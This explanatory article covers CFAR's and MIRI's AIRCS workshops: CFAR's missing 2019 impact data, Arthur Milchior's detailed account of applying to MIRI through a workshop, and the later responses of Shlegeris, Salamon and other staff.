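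### The missing impact data

CFAR had intended to publish more. In its December 2019 report, it promised to give details of its causal estimates "soon" in *2019 Impact Data*. On 30 December, its executive director, Timothy Telleen-Lawton (2019), told readers of *CFAR's 2019 Fundraiser* to expect a post about metrics from Dan Keys, who handled CFAR's data. CFAR also hoped to hire someone to help Keys collect and analyse more data, and it was setting up an outside advisory board that would publish reports on CFAR's progress.

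CFAR does not seem to have published the document, possibly because it cancelled its workshops about ten weeks after promising it. Rice and Naik's chronology lists CFAR's 2017 impact report but nothing similar for 2019. Without the document, readers cannot check how CFAR decided that AIRCS had contributed to nine of the 12 moves, or whether the alumni agreed.

There is no published follow-up of the 12. AIRCS graduates may have been among the staff who were leaving MIRI at the end of 2020. MIRI and CFAR did not update the count after 2019, so it excludes the delayed career changes that CFAR expected, which could have raised the total considerably.

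## What participants, the recruiter and staff reported

The organisers counted people who found work in the field. Arthur Milchior, the logician who had applied to MIRI for an internship, did not find such work, but he wrote the most detailed public account of AIRCS. He published it on his blog and on LessWrong after MIRI turned him down. Shlegeris, Salamon, Kmett and others replied there, and MIRI linked to the review and the discussion in its newsletter.

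Arthur did not say when his workshop took place. He decided to apply in February 2019 and published his account soon after CFAR's public question session that December, so he attended either one of the 2019 workshops or the last one, in early 2020.

### The hiring process

In February 2019, Yudkowsky shared a Facebook post by Shlegeris about jobs at MIRI. Shlegeris urged every software engineer in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, to apply if they could imagine wanting to work there. Arthur, a researcher who sometimes programmed, considered himself only on the edge of the movement. But he needed a salary, and the little he understood of MIRI's work looked fun, so he decided to let MIRI judge whether he was suitable.

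The process began with an online quiz from the recruitment company Triplebyte, which he found extremely easy. Then he had two one-hour calls with a MIRI researcher. In the first, he said he was not convinced that MIRI's work was important. He argued that MIRI depended on donors, so it had a reason to be persuasive whether or not its beliefs were true. The best argument he could find in its favour was that its founders had chosen the problem when they could not have counted on making money from it. He expected this to end his application, but the interviewer didn't seem to mind.

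The second call was technical, with questions on programming and theory and a short exercise. Arthur got some answers wrong, including one about Coq, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. He designed a suitable data structure but could not prove how fast it was, and realised afterwards that the proof was easy.

MIRI then invited Arthur to AIRCS and gave him a programming task to complete in 14 hours over two days. It paid him for the whole time, and two hours' pay was more than a French doctoral student earned in a day. Shlegeris, who was handling his application, later wrote that the rate was below what a Bay Area software contractor would get and that the work was unusually difficult. Arthur could not see why MIRI had invited him to California before it knew his result. Shlegeris replied that he had thought Arthur was very likely to do well, and that Arthur had done well.

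About half a week after the workshop, Shlegeris told Arthur that MIRI had decided not to "move forward with you right now". Arthur wondered whether MIRI had decided after the programming task and kept quiet so that he would still come. Shlegeris wrote that the decision had depended on the workshop. Beforehand, his best guess had been that Arthur knew too little about AI safety to fit in at MIRI immediately, but he thought Arthur was a very good programmer and worth the gamble. At the workshop, he concluded that his guess had been right.

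Arthur answered that he would have liked to hear this guess earlier. He had thought MIRI might be unusual enough to hire developers and give them time to learn the rest, though he admitted he hadn't asked.

Shlegeris had also become stricter about technical ability. In November 2019 he said publicly that since he began recruiting in late 2017, he had come to think MIRI needed to be pickier about its engineers. He asked readers not to be put off by this, and offered to tell anyone who emailed him whether they might be a fit.

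### Inside the workshop

The staff designed the 70-minute sessions for everyone, but the conversations outside them were harder to follow. One participant could cite from memory what researchers had written in specific papers, while others were completely new to the subject. Much of the small talk was about mathematics and programming, and Arthur found it far more technical than the sessions. He especially enjoyed listening to Kmett talk about the theory behind programming languages.

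When participants practised CFAR's techniques, Arthur used personal problems because he did not know how to begin on a question about AI. The sessions were often too short, and the teacher usually lacked time to help everyone. Arthur also thought it strange that CFAR would use these techniques only for AI, when people might need the same help to think about global warming or poverty. He had partly misunderstood, because CFAR taught similar techniques at its mainline workshops, which were not about AI.

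Circling puzzled Arthur more. Staff told his group that every circle was different, and that someone could see many without noticing a resemblance, as with pieces of music. As a computer scientist, he wanted to know what the exercise was for and how he could tell whether he had done it correctly. Putting his feelings into words and examining his own thoughts reminded him of writing his blog. Another participant asked openly why they were circling when they had only four days and were supposed to be talking about AI. Arthur decided to trust the organisers and wait for the point to become clear.

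Staff took care not to let the subject overwhelm people. In one session Salamon asked why thinking about AI risk might be a bad idea. Some answers were that it might help someone build dangerous AI sooner, and that some people would panic and be unable to do anything. Arthur understood Salamon to be setting a rule that participants should not discuss the details of AI safety with anyone who had not asked to hear them.

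Salamon replied that neither she nor AIRCS asked people to follow such a rule. She said she usually followed one herself and explained her caution when people asked for advice. Shlegeris also thought Arthur had substantially misunderstood her. Arthur said he had taken the advice as a general courtesy, like not showing photographs of slaughterhouses to people who haven't chosen to look at them. The three seem to have disagreed mainly about how formal the advice was.

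### A workshop and a job interview

Arthur's main criticism was that the staff wanted him to be open while MIRI was deciding whether to hire him. In the circles, he felt they were asking him to be as honest as possible about his feelings. In the classes on reasoning techniques, they asked him for a personal problem, and one of his biggest was that he had no salary. The person teaching him to solve it might also give MIRI an opinion of him. On the last day he had to complete a feedback form on the workshop, which was part of his job interview, before he knew the result.

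Shlegeris thought this was a poor description of circling and was sorry it had come across that way. But he accepted that the situation was "indeed awkward" and wrote that he wished he knew how to handle it better. He mainly tried to be as open with applicants as he could, which he admitted was often not enough.

His own job was part of the difficulty, because candidates who disagreed with him in class were disagreeing with their interviewer. He said in November 2019 that he handled admissions to AIRCS, taught classes and led discussions at the workshops, and conducted most of the technical interviews for MIRI's engineering jobs.

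One MIRI employee told Arthur to treat the workshop as a place to socialise and perhaps make contacts. Arthur believed that nobody was taking notes on him, but he argued that the workshop was still a job interview, whatever the staff thought of it. Shlegeris confirmed that the workshop had settled the decision, which supports Arthur's view. Other participants were also hoping to work at MIRI.

During a trip to the beach, Arthur raised the problem with Shlegeris. As Arthur remembered it, Shlegeris understood how activities such as circling could be difficult but said there was nothing they could do. Arthur suggested warning applicants beforehand. Shlegeris later wrote that he thought he did warn them, and Arthur accepted that he might have forgotten.

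Arthur also said at the beach that the workshop would be easier if he already knew MIRI was not going to hire him, and quickly added that he was not asking. He admitted in his account that this was dishonest, because he did want to know but thought asking would reduce his chances. Shlegeris explained that he had needed to talk to his colleagues before deciding.

The talk on AI timelines had a similar effect. When Shlegeris asked what was wrong with his comparison of brains and computers, Arthur objected only that it left out the creatures' surroundings and interactions. Privately, he thought the whole argument made no sense. He had taught beginners to program and knew that programs do not work by default. He thought that even with a powerful enough computer, nobody could simulate evolution without a precise plan.

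He kept this to himself because he found it hard to explain and thought it would probably not help him get the job. MIRI was using the workshop to learn how candidates thought, but the pressure of being a candidate led him to withhold some of that information.

On the last night, Arthur was sitting near the fire when Shlegeris and others said they loved recruiting because it led them to work with extremely interesting people, who were hard to find. Arthur felt very awkward but could not say why. A commenter suggested that the remark may have seemed to imply that people MIRI rejected were not interesting. Shlegeris did not quite understand the complaint, but he agreed that it was awkward for people to spend time with those who were considering hiring them.

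Salamon wrote that job applications were perhaps always a little awkward, and that staff were still making small changes in response to feedback. She hoped they would eventually find a better format. Neither she nor Shlegeris suggested having one group of people teach the participants and another assess them.

Ben Pace, who helped run LessWrong, recognised the problem from other gatherings of rationalists and effective altruists, where a casual conversation could affect someone's chances of a job. He thought it had troubled Arthur somewhat more than most people, who he said usually had a strongly positive experience, though he gave no figures. He also defended the method, arguing that an employer and a candidate could understand each other better after several days together than after a two-hour interview.

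### Why the risk was high and what to do about it

Arthur left without knowing why the staff thought the risk was so high or what he could do to reduce it. He agreed that an AI with the wrong goals would be extremely dangerous, and that a hundred researchers should spend their careers on the problem if there was even a 2% chance of AI destroying all life in the next century. He had asked about the risk repeatedly because he wanted to know why the staff believed the chance was at least 2%.

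One person answered that they had followed recent progress in machine learning and thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was fewer than ten breakthroughs away. Another said progress was so fast that AGI was bound to arrive. Arthur objected that fast progress did not guarantee AGI, since even exponential growth never reaches infinity. Staff replied that if AI research stalled, people could still reach AGI by simulating human brains. Arthur thought either route might need decades of basic research, which companies would not pay for and universities were increasingly unable to support.

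By Arthur's account, these answers were about whether and when AGI would arrive. They did not address the other half of his question, which was why its developers would probably fail to give it the right goals.

He also asked a MIRI researcher why there was no lecture on how soon AI might arrive. The researcher did not want to be the one to tell everybody that they were going to die in the next few decades. Arthur sympathised, but thought hearing this was "kind of the point of being there".

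His doubts about timing would have mattered to Shlegeris too. In November 2019, Shlegeris said he would probably not be working on AI safety if he thought there was less than a 30% chance of AGI within 50 years. He also described someone more technically able than himself who thought AGI was unlikely in the next 30 years and chose a more enjoyable job over one at MIRI.

When Arthur asked what he could do, a staff member told him to read the online forums on alignment and write down any ideas he had. He wanted to ask why MIRI needed developers and what he would do there, but he never did. By then he was fairly sure MIRI would reject him, and the question seemed in bad taste. The staff might not have been able to answer it fully anyway. Shlegeris did most of his technical work on research that MIRI kept private, and he had said publicly that he could not answer many questions about it.

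People working on AI safety had no agreed list of tasks to offer either. Shlegeris wrote that their ideas of the problem differed so much that at least half the experts would consider any given line of research misguided. He also thought that important ideas circulated in conversations that were hard to join without strong connections to effective altruist organisations, and that AIRCS helped a bit with that.

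Participants who asked about the workshop's purpose heard that AI safety needed contact with many other fields, because useful ideas might come from any of them. They also heard that alumni could start quickly if the field suddenly needed a lot of people, which Arthur found "a little bit Terminator-ish". Salamon added that she counted it as a good outcome when someone realised that AI safety did not suit them. In December 2019, CFAR had offered to explain why it did so much recruiting and teaching for alignment research but would not be happy doing only that.

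A MIRI employee told Arthur that his questions showed he did not really understand the risks. Arthur suspected that this and his silence during the more abstract discussions were why MIRI rejected him for the internship. He was more surprised that MIRI had considered him than that it had rejected him, because he had told it about his doubts in the first call. Pace thought it was better to look for people with unusual ways of thinking than for people who already agreed. The commenter who had attended "CFAR for ML" believed Arthur had understood the arguments rather well.

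### Corrections and other witnesses

One speaker, who posts as davidad, corrected Arthur's report of a talk about an attempt to simulate the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*. Arthur had written that davidad was glad nobody had succeeded, since the research took place before davidad knew about AI safety. Davidad replied that he had never believed this and wished more neuroscientists were working on the problem. He had meant only that he now preferred to spend his own time on work closer to AI safety. He thought understanding simple nervous systems might help researchers interpret AI systems' decisions. Arthur thanked him, accepted that he had probably misremembered, and said he was starting to be frightened by how much he had got wrong in four days.

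Shlegeris also disagreed with several of the remarks Arthur attributed to people. Arthur linked to Shlegeris's comment at the top of the account but left the text unchanged, because he considered the misunderstandings part of his experience. He did not name people he had spoken to privately, so readers cannot check most of those conversations with the other person.

Arthur's memory is more reliable about what happened to him and how he felt about it. Shlegeris did not dispute the main steps of the application and, most importantly, confirmed that the workshop decided the outcome. Arthur tried to write as much as possible before hearing from MIRI, but he wrote slowly and MIRI answered quickly. He thought the rejection had probably influenced his account. He also said he would have been less free to describe the process if MIRI had taken him on, which may be one reason successful candidates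 have written so little.

One applicant's account cannot show how common his discomfort was, and he warned that people who were not seeking a job would have had a different experience. He appreciated the workshop, hoped his review would seem positive overall, and did not want it read as a complaint. He wrote what he would have liked to read before applying.

Kmett's view was much more favourable, though he worked for MIRI. He went to so many workshops partly because he did not want to give other functional programmers the wrong impression of MIRI. He greatly enjoyed talking to Arthur, whose knowledge of logic and automata was exactly what he needed at the time, and was sorry that MIRI had not gone further with the application. Nobody else who attended in 2019 seems to have published an account as detailed as Arthur's.

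### What staff said later

In October 2021, Salamon agreed that CFAR had been about 60% a hiring ground for MIRI for the previous few years. She wrote that MIRI had paid AIRCS's direct expenses and lent researchers to help run it "in order to recruit" for particular research programmes. This emphasises hiring more than her reply to Arthur, in which she had called AIRCS only partly a recruiting programme, and it makes his discomfort easier to understand.

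MIRI had since ended those research programmes, and Salamon said this was the main reason AIRCS had not returned once vaccines were available. MIRI itself had not linked the end of the series to its change of research. Salamon was still interested in running similar workshops if other groups would pay the direct costs or lend researchers. A former CFAR employee recalled that AIRCS had started as a more or less independent project that sometimes used CFAR's logistical support, and had grown into one of the two or three most important things CFAR did.

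Salamon later also reconsidered combining AI safety with rationality training. She had hoped that working on AI safety would keep CFAR's rationality teaching in touch with reality, but concluded that it had not done so enough. A commenter thought the two subjects should never have shared a workshop, because people working on AI safety get little quick feedback on whether they are right. Arthur had made a similar complaint about circling.

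Salamon disagreed in part. She said that people could sometimes tell whether they were making progress on basic questions, such as what intelligence is, and that this work had improved CFAR's curriculum. She still thought the subjects could go very well together if the people teaching them could avoid pursuing power, persuasion or the appearance of progress.
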